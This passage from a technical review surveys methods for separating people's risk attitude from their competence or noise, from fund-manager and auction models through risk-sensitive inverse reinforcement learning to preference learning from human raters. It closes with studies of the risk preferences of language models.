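Koijen applied the models to US share funds from 1992 to 2006, using 1,273 manager-fund pairs with at least three years of data. The simple version worked badly. Most funds have a beta close to 1, so the formula gave almost every manager a γ close to B/σ. It also gave different values for the same manager across funds with different benchmarks. The variant in which managers care about beating the benchmark did no better, implying extremely high risk aversion and average alphas of 6 to 12 per cent a year.

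To solve this problem, Koijen assumed that managers also care about how their fund ranks in size among its competitors. This allows a manager to be more averse to active risk than to market risk. With this assumption, the median γ was 2.5 and the mean was 5.2, raised by a few very cautious managers. The median A was 0.14 and the mean was 0.28. The average alpha was 1.57 per cent a year before costs and almost zero after them. About 13 per cent of managers reliably earned back their costs, compared with 9 per cent under the standard method.

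Some managers ran funds in more than one style, so the estimates for the same person can be checked against each other. Across 105 such comparisons, the estimates of a manager's γ in the two styles had a correlation of 0.65, while the estimates of ability had a correlation of 0.33. The correlation for γ is encouraging, since a person's risk attitude should not change much from one fund to another. The lower correlation for ability is plausible, because someone may be good at picking small companies but not large ones.

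More able managers were also much more risk-averse, with a correlation of about 0.8. Koijen suggests that people with little ability become fund managers only if they are unusually willing to take risks. The method may also explain part of the correlation. In the simple formulas, ability (A) equals risk aversion (γ) times active risk, so overestimating a manager's risk aversion also means overestimating their ability.

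The 2014 article uses data from 1985 to 2008 and adds managers' pay to the model. Mante (2015) explains in a digest of the article that a fund's alpha in this model depends on ability, risk preferences and how strongly the manager's pay depends on performance. Two managers with the same ability and risk attitude may take different risks because their contracts differ. A learner that ignored pay could wrongly attribute the effects of a bonus scheme to the manager's appetite for risk.

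### Changing the problem but not the person

Koijen's method relies on the assumption that a manager's ability does not affect the benchmark's return. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes a factor from one part of a problem but allows it to matter in another.

*Revealed Expectations and Learning Biases* uses a different restriction to separate fund managers' risk aversion from their beliefs. It assumes that each manager has a single level of risk aversion, γ, but a separate expected return for every asset. In the simplest case, where assets move independently, doubling γ halves every holding and leaves the proportions unchanged. An observer who knows the assets' volatilities can infer from those proportions which assets the manager is relatively optimistic about. The manager's overall optimism is still hard to separate from γ, as it was for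 the trader with only one risky investment.

Another option is to measure attitudes away from the job. *Loss averse preferences, performance and career* asked 194 fund managers in Sweden whether they would take part in various lotteries. It used the answers to estimate how strongly each manager disliked losses, and compared this with the manager's investment decisions. This method assumes that people have the same attitudes when they invest other people's money as when they play a lottery.

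Auctions offer a clear example of an exclusion restriction. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidding more improves the chance of winning but reduces the profit from winning, so a risk-averse bidder will bid closer to what the item is worth to them than a risk-neutral one would. An observer cannot tell from a high bid whether the bidder values the item highly or is afraid of losing the auction.

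Emmanuel Guerre, Isabelle Perrigne and Quang Vuong showed in 2009 that changes in the number of bidders can separate the two. Suppose each bidder's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and that all bidders have the same constant relative risk aversion, γ, over their profit, with γ below 1. With n bidders, someone who values the item at v should bid

b = v(n − 1)/(n − γ)

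The table compares two groups of bidders who would make the same bids in auctions with two participants.

| γ | Highest possible value | Highest bid with two bidders | Highest bid with three bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $50 | $67 |
| 0.5 | $75 | $50 | $60 |

Two-bidder auctions cannot distinguish these groups, however many are observed, because both groups' bids have the same distribution. Adding a third bidder makes both groups bid more, but the risk-averse group has less room to raise its bids because it was already bidding close to its values. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong prove that the same kind of comparison can identify risk aversion without assuming a particular utility function or distribution of values.

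The comparison works only if the number of bidders is unrelated to how much they value the item. If better items attract more bidders, bids will rise partly because values are higher, and the observer will underestimate risk aversion. The proof also assumes that people bid according to the theory, so it does not cover bidders who misjudge their chances.

The same approach could make the radiologist study less dependent on normal distributions. Chan and colleagues note that if the consequences of a diagnosis changed while a radiologist's skill stayed the same, researchers could observe several points on that radiologist's ROC curve. A shortage of antibiotics might have this effect, since it would make false alarms more harmful without changing what the X-rays look like. But if radiologists responded by examining each X-ray for longer, their accuracy would probably improve, and the new points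 would lie on a different curve.

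## Inferring risk attitude from demonstrated actions

Koijen's method and the auction study both depend on something that stays the same while the problem changes. Inverse reinforcement learning often starts with only a record of what a demonstrator did in a series of situations. Researchers who have added risk attitude to it have mostly assumed a level of competence. Some assume that the demonstrator never makes a mistake, while others allow mistakes but set the amount of noise in advance.

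### A hidden taste for risk

Many current methods descend from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It allows for an imperfect demonstrator by giving each possible sequence of actions and events a probability proportional to

(chance of the random events) × exp(total reward)

In a deterministic environment, this formula is softmax choice between whole sequences of actions, with λ set to 1. If outcomes are random, it also gives favorable outcomes a higher probability than they really have, as though the person could partly influence chance events.

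A person who cares only about the average should be indifferent between one point for certain and a coin toss for zero or two points, and so choose each half the time. The formula gives the certain point a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the coin toss a weight of ½e⁰ + ½e² ≈ 4.19, so it predicts that the person will toss the coin 61 per cent of the time. If all the prizes are five times as large, it predicts 99 per cent. A learner that uses this formula and sees a risk-neutral person choose the two options equally often will infer that the person likes gambling but has some other reason to like the safe option.

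Ziebart corrected this in a 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The corrected formula applies a person's randomness only to their own actions, given what they know at the time, and averages over chance events. The prediction for the coin toss is then 50 per cent, whatever the size of the prizes. The model now assumes people are risk-neutral instead of risk-seeking, so the learner still has to explain real caution through the rewards.

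### Why adjusting the rewards is not enough

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give an example of caution that rewards cannot easily explain. A person faces the same choice twice, once after earning €1,000 and once after earning nothing. The safe option pays €50, and the risky one pays either €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to choose the risky option after earning €1,000 and the safe one after earning nothing.

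If the risky option pays out half the time, someone whose utility is the square root of their total earnings (γ = 0.5) does exactly this.

| Earned so far | Utility of safe option | Average utility of risky option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 7.07 | 6.12 | Safe |
| €1,000 | 32.40 | 32.77 | Risky |

In most inverse reinforcement learning, the reward for each step depends only on the current situation and action, and the learner adds up these rewards, so past rewards cannot affect which action is best. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that rewards of this kind cannot express most risk-sensitive goals.

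This limitation can make a risk attitude look like incompetence. If the person in the example has €1,000 on half of the occasions, an observer who ignores past earnings will see them choose each option half the time. Under a softmax choice model, that looks like either indifference between the options or completely random choice, even though the person never made a mistake.

The observer could treat each running total of earnings as a different situation, but Lazzati and Metelli point out that the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An observer who doesn't know the rewards cannot calculate the totals, and would have to include in each situation's description everything the person has done so far.

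### Early methods for cautious demonstrators

One of the first ways to infer risk attitude directly was to change the model of how the demonstrator evaluates uncertain costs. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Sumeet Singh and colleagues assumed that people use a coherent risk measure, a rule for scoring uncertain costs that meets four consistency conditions. For example, the score for two risks together cannot exceed the sum of their separate scores. Every such rule is equivalent to calculating the average cost under each probability distribution in a set and using the highest average as the score, so a wider set means more caution.

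Conditional value at risk, one of these rules, averages losses over only the worst cases. Suppose the car ahead has a 30 per cent chance of braking, which would lose a close follower 10 points, while hanging back always loses five. Following closely loses three points on average. A driver who considers only the worst 35 per cent of cases puts the average loss from following closely at 8.6 points (0.3 × 10/0.35) and so hangs back. This driver acts as if the chance of braking were 86 per cent.

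Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people, who used a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead had a 30 per cent chance each of carrying on as before, accelerating or braking, and a 10 per cent chance of changing lanes. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and used it to predict another minute.

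Across the ten drivers, the model's errors in predicting the distance to the car ahead were on average 11 per cent smaller than those of a risk-neutral model. The improvement was largest, at 22 per cent, for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back and acted as if the chance of braking were between 50 and 85 per cent, but only 3 per cent for one who stayed about three car lengths back. For the most cautious driver, both models inferred nearly the same priorities among goals such as staying close and driving smoothly, so the better predictions came mainly from the risk measure.

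The model does not show why a driver was cautious. The driver may be mistaken about the odds or may give extra weight to a known risk, and the same is true of the household that buys insurance as if a 5 per cent chance were 10 per cent. Singh and colleagues treat it as an advantage that their framework covers both known risks and uncertain odds. That is an advantage for prediction, but a learner with accurate odds must distinguish between the two explanations.

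They also used the same reaction timing for all ten drivers and did not fit the noise parameter. A driver who kept farther back to allow for slow reactions would therefore have appeared risk-averse, like the three-second driver on the motorway.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) bases its model on prospect theory. People in this model judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and may be cautious about gains but bold about losses. They choose actions by softmax, with the parameter λ controlling how noisy their choices are. The method can in principle estimate λ jointly with the parameters for risk attitude, but Ratliff and Mazumdar fixed λ at 4 in their experiments to study the other parameters.

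The method was tested on simulated people. Some crossed a grid with rewards and penalties, and others decided whether to accept a ride at the current price or wait. The ride example used real prices and travel times from Washington, D.C. In both settings, the fitted models came close to the simulated people's true choice probabilities.

In one test, the learner was deliberately given the wrong model. The simulated person was cautious about gains and bold about losses, but the learner assumed an exponential value function, which cannot represent both attitudes. It still correctly predicted the person's most likely route across the grid, but its choice probabilities were more than three times as far from the true ones as the correct model's were. Predicting what someone usually does is therefore weak evidence that a learner has correctly inferred their risk attitude.

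### A utility function for the whole task

Lazzati and Metelli return to expected utility, but apply it to the total reward at the end of a task. They assume that the demonstrator chooses the plan with the highest value of

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each of H steps. The rewards describe the task and U describes the risk attitude. A plan can now depend on what the person has earned so far, as in the example with €1,000. In one four-step problem, Lazzati and Metelli show that even the best plan that ignores past earnings loses half a unit of utility, on a scale from zero to four.

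The observer must already know the rewards, and the demonstrator must know the odds and plan perfectly. Under these assumptions the demonstrator is fully competent, so the utility function U has to account for everything the demonstrator does. Lazzati and Metelli consider inferring both the rewards and U more interesting and challenging, but leave that for future work.

Even with these assumptions, behaviour in a single environment usually fits many utility functions. If someone with no earnings takes €50 over an even chance of €150, the observer learns only that U(50) is more than half of U(150). If the utility function has constant relative risk aversion γ, then γ could be anything above about 0.37. Values in that range can predict different choices at different odds. If the chance of winning rose to 80 per cent, someone with a γ of 0.4 would gamble, while someone with a γ of 0.9 would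 still take the €50.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit the demonstrations perfectly and yet share no best plan in a new environment, whether the odds or the rewards have changed. Copying the demonstrator's attitude is unsafe even in the original environment, because a plan that is nearly optimal under one function can fall short by a full unit of utility under the other.

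Demonstrations from several environments narrow the possibilities. If the observer sees all the best plans for every possible combination of odds and rewards, only one utility function fits. The proof requires at least three situations, two actions and two steps. For example, as the chance of winning €150 rises, the person eventually gives up the certain €50. Someone with a γ of 0.5 switches at about 58 per cent, so their U(50) is about 58 per cent of U(150). Repeating this for other amounts would trace out the whole curve.

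This is like a price list with unlimited rows, and as with a price list, a careless choice near the switching point would change the estimate. The result assumes perfect planning, so it is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility argument. It also assumes that the person has the same utility function in every environment.

Lazzati and Metelli provide two algorithms for limited data. The first tests a utility function that the observer proposes. In each environment, it estimates the highest achievable expected utility and subtracts what the demonstrator achieved. The function passes if the total shortfall is small enough. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee accuracy for one proposed function, and raises the bound for testing many functions at once about sixteenfold.

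The second algorithm searches for a utility function that fits the demonstrator's behavior. It starts with a guess, works out the best plan under that guess, and compares the totals the plan would produce with those the demonstrator obtained. It then lowers the utility of totals that the plan reaches more often than the demonstrator and raises the utility of those the demonstrator reaches more often. It ensures that more reward never means less utility, then repeats. Both algorithms round the totals to a grid to keep the calculations manageable.

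To test the model on people, the researchers asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step problem with monetary rewards. Ten of them gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned, which a model that ignores past earnings cannot explain. But careless answers could produce the same pattern, so the count alone does not show that utility over total earnings is the right explanation.

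On these answers, the search algorithm worked fastest when it changed the utility function in very large steps. Lazzati and Metelli think this is partly because many functions fit the behaviour in one environment. In simulations with several environments, fewer functions fitted, and the algorithm often worked best with much smaller steps.

Other recent methods match the spread of a demonstrator's results. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers the full distribution of returns from demonstrations by risk-sensitive experts. In simulated control tasks, a version that matched only the average was worse at learning risk-averse behaviour. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) makes matching the return distribution the goal of imitation, so that the learner copies the demonstrator's risk profile. However, the spread of someone's results depends on skill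 as well as risk attitude. A clumsy driver and a bold one may have equally many near misses, and a learner that matches the distribution will reproduce them whichever the cause.

### Learning from uncertain decisions

A demonstrator's risk attitude affects their actions only when outcomes are uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if every action has a certain result, the utility function does not affect which plan is best. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell (2021) reached a related conclusion for inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make separate yes-or-no decisions and infers how bad that person considers each kind of mistake.

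A radiologist should diagnose pneumonia when its probability exceeds a threshold, c, which depends on how they weigh misses against false alarms. For the average radiologist in the study by Chan and colleagues, c is 13 per cent. If every X-ray were so clear that the probability was always zero or one, radiologists with any c between these values would make identical diagnoses. An observer can therefore learn about c only from doubtful cases.

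The number of decisions the observer needs therefore depends on how often cases fall near the cutoff. One case less than a percentage point below c and another less than a point above it are enough to place c within one point. If the cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, about 370 decisions give a 95 per cent chance of seeing both. If cases near the cutoff are ten times rarer, the observer needs about 3,700. These figures assume that the observer knows the probabilities and that the person applies the cutoff without error.

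Laidlaw and Russell show that the observer can also infer c from people whose judgement is limited. For example, a doctor might consider only a patient's temperature and diagnose pneumonia whenever it is above 38.5°C. If that is the best rule available to the doctor, and 13 per cent of patients at exactly 38.5°C have pneumonia, then the doctor's c is 13 per cent. An observer who assumed that the doctor also used the X-ray would struggle to explain why the doctor sent home many patients with clear signs of pneumonia.

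Inverse decision theory requires the observer to know which information or rules the person uses, although Laidlaw and Russell also give conditions under which partial knowledge is enough. It also assumes that the person makes the best possible use of those rules. It can therefore separate preferences from a lack of information, but it can't handle the overconfident radiologist, whose cutoff is based on a mistaken view of their own accuracy. Like the radiologist study, it infers how bad the person considers one kind of error relative to another, which may reflect beliefs about harm as well as risk attitude.

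### Choosing which situations to observe

If uncertain cases near a cutoff are the most useful, a learner that can influence what happens should look for them. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds this idea to the method based on coherent risk measures. In the simpler version of that method, each demonstration can rule out some of the odds the person might be considering, which shrinks the estimated set, but many demonstrations rule out nothing new. In one example, the 10th and 29th demonstrations improved the estimate, but the 31st and 47th did not.

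A robot working alongside a person often causes the disturbances the person has to deal with, so it can choose its next move partly to see how the person responds. For each possible disturbance, Chen and colleagues' algorithm simulates many responses and estimates how much the resulting information would differ from what it already has. It then picks disturbances at random, favouring those likely to provide new information. In their experiments, this made the estimates converge faster and vary less.

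The method is this fast because it assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Each demonstration permanently rules out some risk attitudes, so one careless action could rule out the person's true one. A learner that seeks out unfamiliar situations may also be more likely to see such mistakes.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) also choose their questions as they go, but allow for wrong answers. A distortion riskmetric scores a gamble by ranking its possible losses and weighting each according to its rank. The family includes conditional value at risk and some measures of spread that ignore the average.

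The learner starts with 19 candidate measures and presents the person with pairs of portfolios to choose between. After each choice, it raises the probability of the candidates consistent with that choice and lowers the probability of the others. It usually picks the question that best separates the two leading candidates, and occasionally one that separates two candidates picked at random.

In the experiments, each answer multiplied the odds of a candidate measure that agreed with it, relative to one that disagreed, by only about 1.22. This small factor stops the learner from relying too much on any single answer. If an agent chooses the option it prefers 60 per cent of the time, 100 questions that separate the true measure from a rival will produce, on average, 60 answers for the true measure and 40 for the rival. That lead of 20 answers multiplies the true measure's odds against the rival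 by about 55. In Liu and colleagues' simulations with such an agent, the algorithm could provisionally identify the true measure after about 100 questions.

Random mistakes slow this method down but do not bias it the way they bias a count of safe choices on a price list. As long as the person is right more than half the time on every question, the true measure gains support over a rival, on average, whenever the two predict different choices. This holds even if most of the questions favour the risky option.

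The condition may not hold for real people, and the experiments used only simulated agents. Someone who consistently misreads a certain kind of portfolio could be wrong more than half the time on questions that include it. The learner would then become increasingly confident in the wrong measure. It does better when the true measure is missing from the list, and in the simulations it settled on a similar candidate.

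Liu and colleagues' method tolerates decision noise but does not estimate how much there is. They observe that the probabilities settle faster and more smoothly when the agent is more consistent. A next step would be to estimate the noise by counting how many answers agree with the measure that the algorithm finally selects. If 60 out of 100 agree and the measure is correct, the person probably departs from their own preferences about 40 per cent of the time.

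*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators. The observer sets a limit in advance on how far each demonstrator's average reward might fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

Two poor demonstrators can sometimes reveal what a good one would do. Suppose a delivery firm gives speed a weight of w and fuel economy a weight of 1 − w. One courier always takes a route that scores one for speed and zero for economy, and another takes a route with the opposite scores. A third, unused route scores 0.7 on both, so its weighted score is 0.7 whatever w is. If each courier's weighted score is at most 0.2 below the best available, the first courier's route implies that w is at least 0.5, and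 the second's implies that it is at most 0.5. So w must be exactly 0.5, which makes the third route the best.

The answer depends heavily on the stated limits. If the observer says each courier is at most 0.1 points below the best, no value of w fits. If the limit is 0.5 points, w could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and the third route may not be the best. Kim and colleagues prove that the method can work without a near-optimal demonstrator, but only if the demonstrations are varied enough and the limits do not exclude the true reward.

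The method uses stated limits rather than a statistical model of each demonstrator's noise, because such models tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when it is a common mistake. However, the method does not account for risk attitude. A cautious courier who accepts a slower average journey to avoid an occasional long delay would count as a poor performer, as would a darts player who aims at a safe part of the board.

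### Fitting both at once

Most of these methods identify either risk attitude or competence by fixing at least part of the other.

| Method | What the learner infers | What the researcher fixes or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | Rewards | Risk neutrality and softmax noise |
| Singh and colleagues | Costs and risk measure | Noise and reaction timing |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Attitudes to gains and losses | Noise, although the method could fit it |
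| Lazzati and Metelli | Utility function | Known rewards and no mistakes |
| Laidlaw and Russell | Relative cost of errors | Best use of limited information |
| Chen and colleagues | Risk measure | No mistakes |
| Liu and colleagues | Risk measure | Right answers more than half the time |
| Kim and colleagues | Rewards | Risk neutrality and a limit on each person's shortfall |

Only Ratliff and Mazumdar's method is designed to estimate both risk attitude and decision noise, but they did not estimate both in their experiments. Even if they had, λ would not have captured consistent errors of judgement.

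Another possibility is to add softmax errors to Lazzati and Metelli's model. They set utility to zero at the lowest possible total reward and to a fixed number at the highest, so λ would measure noise relative to that range, much as in Wilcox's contextual utility model. This should usually avoid the problem with ordinary softmax, in which very cautious people seem to gamble more often. The observer would still need demonstrations from several environments, including some in which one action is clearly best at any level of risk aversion, so that choosing a different action can be identified as a mistake.

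## What comparisons between outputs reveal about risk appetite

In preference learning, researchers usually call the demonstrator a rater. A rater's choices depend on judgement, decision noise and risk attitude, but the comparisons developers usually collect contain little information about risk attitude.

### The logistic model

The standard model is softmax choice with only two options. If outputs A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the rater prefers A with probability

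P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The noise parameter λ is missing because developers usually set it to 1 and let the scale of the rewards account for the noise. A program then looks for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most likely. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), using people's choices between short clips of behaviour.

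Suppose an AI assistant plans three holidays, one poor, one decent and one excellent, and each is certain to go as planned. A rater comparing them picks the decent holiday over the poor one 88 per cent of the time, and the excellent one over the decent one 73 per cent of the time. The model turns these frequencies into rewards of 0, 2 and 3. An assistant that maximises average reward would then give up the certain decent holiday for a gamble between the excellent and poor ones only if the chance of the excellent one were at least two in three.

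That two-in-three figure comes entirely from how often the rater made mistakes, since none of the choices involved risk. The rater may have erred more on the second pair because decent and excellent itineraries look alike on paper. The same person might take the gamble at even odds.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what could be learned from unlimited comparisons of outcomes that are certain. A rater who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the outcomes. One whose mistakes follow the logistic formula also reveals how far apart the outcomes are in reward. This extra information comes from assuming that the error rate depends on the gap in reward in exactly this way. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the gaps.

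The order of outcomes alone is often not enough to show whether a risky action is better on average than a safe one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns nothing and a risky one has equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10 points. Anyone would rank the prize first and the loss last, whether the prize is worth 9 points or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the prize is worth more than 10.

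To learn the rater's risk attitude without relying on the noise formula, the developer has to ask about gambles. In the holiday example, the rater could choose between the decent holiday for certain and a chance p of the excellent one. If the rater picks each option half the time when p is 50 per cent, the decent holiday's utility is halfway between those of the other two. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a rater who follows expected utility, a full set of such preferences fixes the utility of every outcome, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

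A rater who compares two chatbot answers is usually choosing between gambles with unstated odds. If the answers are about whether to have an operation, the rater will probably never see the result of following either one. The rater's preference may reflect either caution or a mistaken belief about the danger, as a household's decision to buy insurance can.

### Judging by outcome or by odds

When raters do see results, they can judge a decision by how it turned out or by the odds at the time. Suppose overtaking on a blind bend has a 95 per cent chance of saving time worth 1 point and a 5 per cent chance of a crash that loses 100, while waiting earns nothing. Overtaking loses 4.05 points on average, but it goes well in 95 per cent of clips, and a rater who judges by results will prefer it in those clips. If the learner assigns its rewards to actions, the logistic model will turn that 95 per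 cent into an advantage of 2.9 points for overtaking.

A learner that assigns rewards to results can tell that crashing is worse than waiting but will struggle to learn how much worse. If raters prefer waiting to crashing in all of 1,000 comparisons, a loss of 10 points for crashing explains their choices almost as well as a loss of 100. If the learner settled on 10, it would overtake, because overtaking would then gain 0.45 points on average.

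Knox and colleagues call the total reward within a clip its partial return, and criticise the usual assumption that raters consider nothing else. Under that assumption, a rater could prefer a bad decision that turned out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. They propose that raters look instead at regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

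V*(s) is the average total reward from situation s if the person makes the best possible decisions from then on. Q*(s, a) is the average if the person first takes action a and then makes the best possible decisions. Overtaking on the bend has a regret of 4.05 whether or not the car crashes, and waiting has a regret of zero. Under the logistic formula, a rater who judges by regret prefers waiting 98 per cent of the time, even when the other clip shows a successful overtake.

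Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best plans as the true one. In their example, a rater who compares by regret ranks both outcomes of the risky action above the safe outcome if the prize is worth 11 points, and below it if the prize is worth 9. But regret is defined in terms of average reward. A cautious rater who turns down the gamble with the 11-point prize will look like someone who values the prize at less than 10, so the learner will still mistake risk attitude for a difference in reward.

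Fifty people made 1,812 choices between short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van lost money with each move, earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 if it hit a sheep. The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model, with an average error score of 0.57 against 0.62, while guessing scored 0.69. The regret model also usually led to better driving when the learner had few comparisons.

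This is good evidence that people consider where a clip leaves the van as well as what it earned along the way. Every move in the game had a fixed result, so it doesn't show how people treat luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that training or the design of the questions could influence which they choose.

Raters also need more competence to judge by odds than to judge by results. A rater who believes the chance of a crash on the bend is only 0.5 per cent will think overtaking gains half a point on average and will prefer it, as a bold rater might. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes raters can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

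*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the opposite mismatch, in which raters judge by regret but the learner assumes that they judge by results. On the blind bend, the learner would conclude that overtaking itself loses 4.05 points. A car acting on that conclusion would still wait even if its sensors cut the chance of a crash to 0.1 per cent, when overtaking would gain 0.9 points. The main method of fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), so the method does not settle which is right.

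### Raters of unequal expertise

Developers usually combine choices from many raters and assume that all the raters are equally noisy. Even a few careless raters can then distort the estimate of how bad severe outcomes are. Suppose raters compare an ordinary journey with one that has either a delay, which is 2 points worse, or a crash, which is 20 points worse. Nine-tenths of the raters follow the logistic formula and the rest answer at random.

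| Outcome | True loss | Careful raters who prefer the ordinary journey | All raters who prefer it | Loss the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2 | 88% | 84% | 1.7 |
| Crash | 20 | Almost 100% | 95% | 2.9 |

A crash is ten times as bad as a delay, but the learner infers that it is only 1.75 times as bad. To avoid a certain delay, the learner would accept up to a 57 per cent chance of a crash, when the limit should be 10 per cent. Adding an equal number of direct comparisons between delays and crashes would raise the inferred ratio only to about 2.7. The ratio is too low because the logistic formula assigns almost no probability to mistakes about very bad outcomes. When some raters make such mistakes anyway, the learner lowers its estimate of how bad those outcomes are.

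One remedy, also used by economists, is to give each rater j a separate noise parameter, λⱼ, and estimate it together with the rewards. If raters share the same preferences and compare many of the same outputs, the learner can identify careless raters because their choices fit the common rewards poorly. Their λⱼ falls towards zero, so their answers have little effect on the estimated rewards. The learner must still fix the overall scale, for example by setting the average λⱼ to 1.

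This remedy can backfire when raters differ in anything besides noise. If nine raters turn down a gamble and a tenth consistently accepts it, the model will treat the tenth as unreliable, although that person may simply be less averse to risk. Similarly, if eight of ten raters overlook the danger of the blind bend, the two experts who notice it will get low values of λⱼ. Asking the same question twice would help, because someone who chooses at random will often change their answer. It would show that the tenth rater and the two experts are consistent, but not whether they disagree because of attitude or judgement.

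Researchers have mostly tried to make learners robust to unreliable raters. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, provide a benchmark with simulated raters who are irrational in various ways, since testing every method on real people would be too slow. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute noise in the data to raters' diverse backgrounds. Their method learns a distribution of possible rewards instead of the usual single value, then trains a risk-sensitive learner on it. The learner's attitude to risk is a design choice and may not match that of the raters, who may be bold.

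### Testing whether learners acquire raters' risk attitudes

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) made an early attempt to test this directly in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They call an agent risk-aligned if it acts in accordance with its user's risk preference, and they designed simple grid tasks to check whether agents of the kind Christiano and colleagues had introduced were risk-aligned. They identify two obstacles to this alignment, which are that the questions put to raters may elicit no information about risk and that the agent's training does not explicitly account for it. They published the work as a one-page abstract without figures, so it does not show how far the agents' behaviour departed from what users wanted.

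Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, address the first obstacle by comparing actions with uncertain results. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians and ran each action 50 times to find its range of outcomes. Simulated raters then chose between actions. Some cared only about the average reward, while others followed prospect theory, giving rare events extra weight and counting losses at least 2.25 times as heavily as gains. One learner assumed that all raters cared only about the average, while the other estimated the raters' risk attitude along with the rewards.

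When the raters followed prospect theory, the second learner chose much better actions in new scenes. The first learner's choices stayed worse even with more data, probably because it had distorted the rewards to explain the raters' caution. When the raters cared only about the average outcome, the first learner did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the second learner separated risk attitude from reward correctly, because Tung and colleagues scored it on its choices, not its estimates. The simulated raters also knew the exact odds, whereas a real person would have to take in 50 possible outcomes for each action and might misjudge them.

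*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes a way to run such a test with people. Participants choose between lotteries and then describe their preferences in writing. One AI agent uses the choices, and another uses the description, to predict what the person will choose in 13 new pairs of lotteries. The participants do not know that their own answers to these pairs will be used to score the agents, so they have no reason to make those answers match what they said or did earlier. However, because the agents are scored against a person's choices, an agent could score well by predicting that person's regular mistakes.

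Clatterbuck and colleagues consider people's track records and descriptions of their general attitude to risk more reliable evidence than their choices between lotteries. They therefore suggest that assigning users to ready-made risk classes may work better than learning from each user's choices. But track records and descriptions may both reflect competence as well as risk attitude.

### Training language models to have a chosen risk attitude

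Most recent work on risk in preference training gives the model an attitude that the developer or user has chosen. Much of it builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of outputs without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of an output as

r(A) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A))

plus a term that is the same for both outputs and cancels out. Here π(A) is the probability that the model produces A, π₀(A) is the probability before this training, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. DPO puts these rewards into the logistic formula and adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. It therefore inherits that formula's assumptions about noise.

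Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, used DPO to match a model's risk attitude to descriptions of fictional people. They first had the model classify each person. Meta's Llama 3 labelled 44 per cent of the men as risk-loving but only 4 per cent of the women. They then trained the model to prefer statements that fitted the label, such as one expressing a liking for risky bets, over statements that did not. No human raters took part, so the training imposed the model's own stereotypes.

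The training on statements carried over to gambles and shifted the weight Llama gave to losses relative to gains in the intended direction. The weight rose from 0.32 to 0.55 when Llama role-played people who were cautious about both gains and losses, and fell from 0.42 to 0.16 when it role-played people who sought risk in both. Even at 0.55, losses counted for less than gains, so the training did not make the model cautious about losses. The usual estimate for real people is 2.25. The model's attitude to gains hardly changed.

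Models can also be cautious without any such training. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments and found them all risk-averse, to different degrees. This does not show that the models learned caution from raters, because the study did not isolate the effect of human comparisons. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned one model towards preset levels of risk aversion, which it matched closely. Neither experiment used raters' attitudes.

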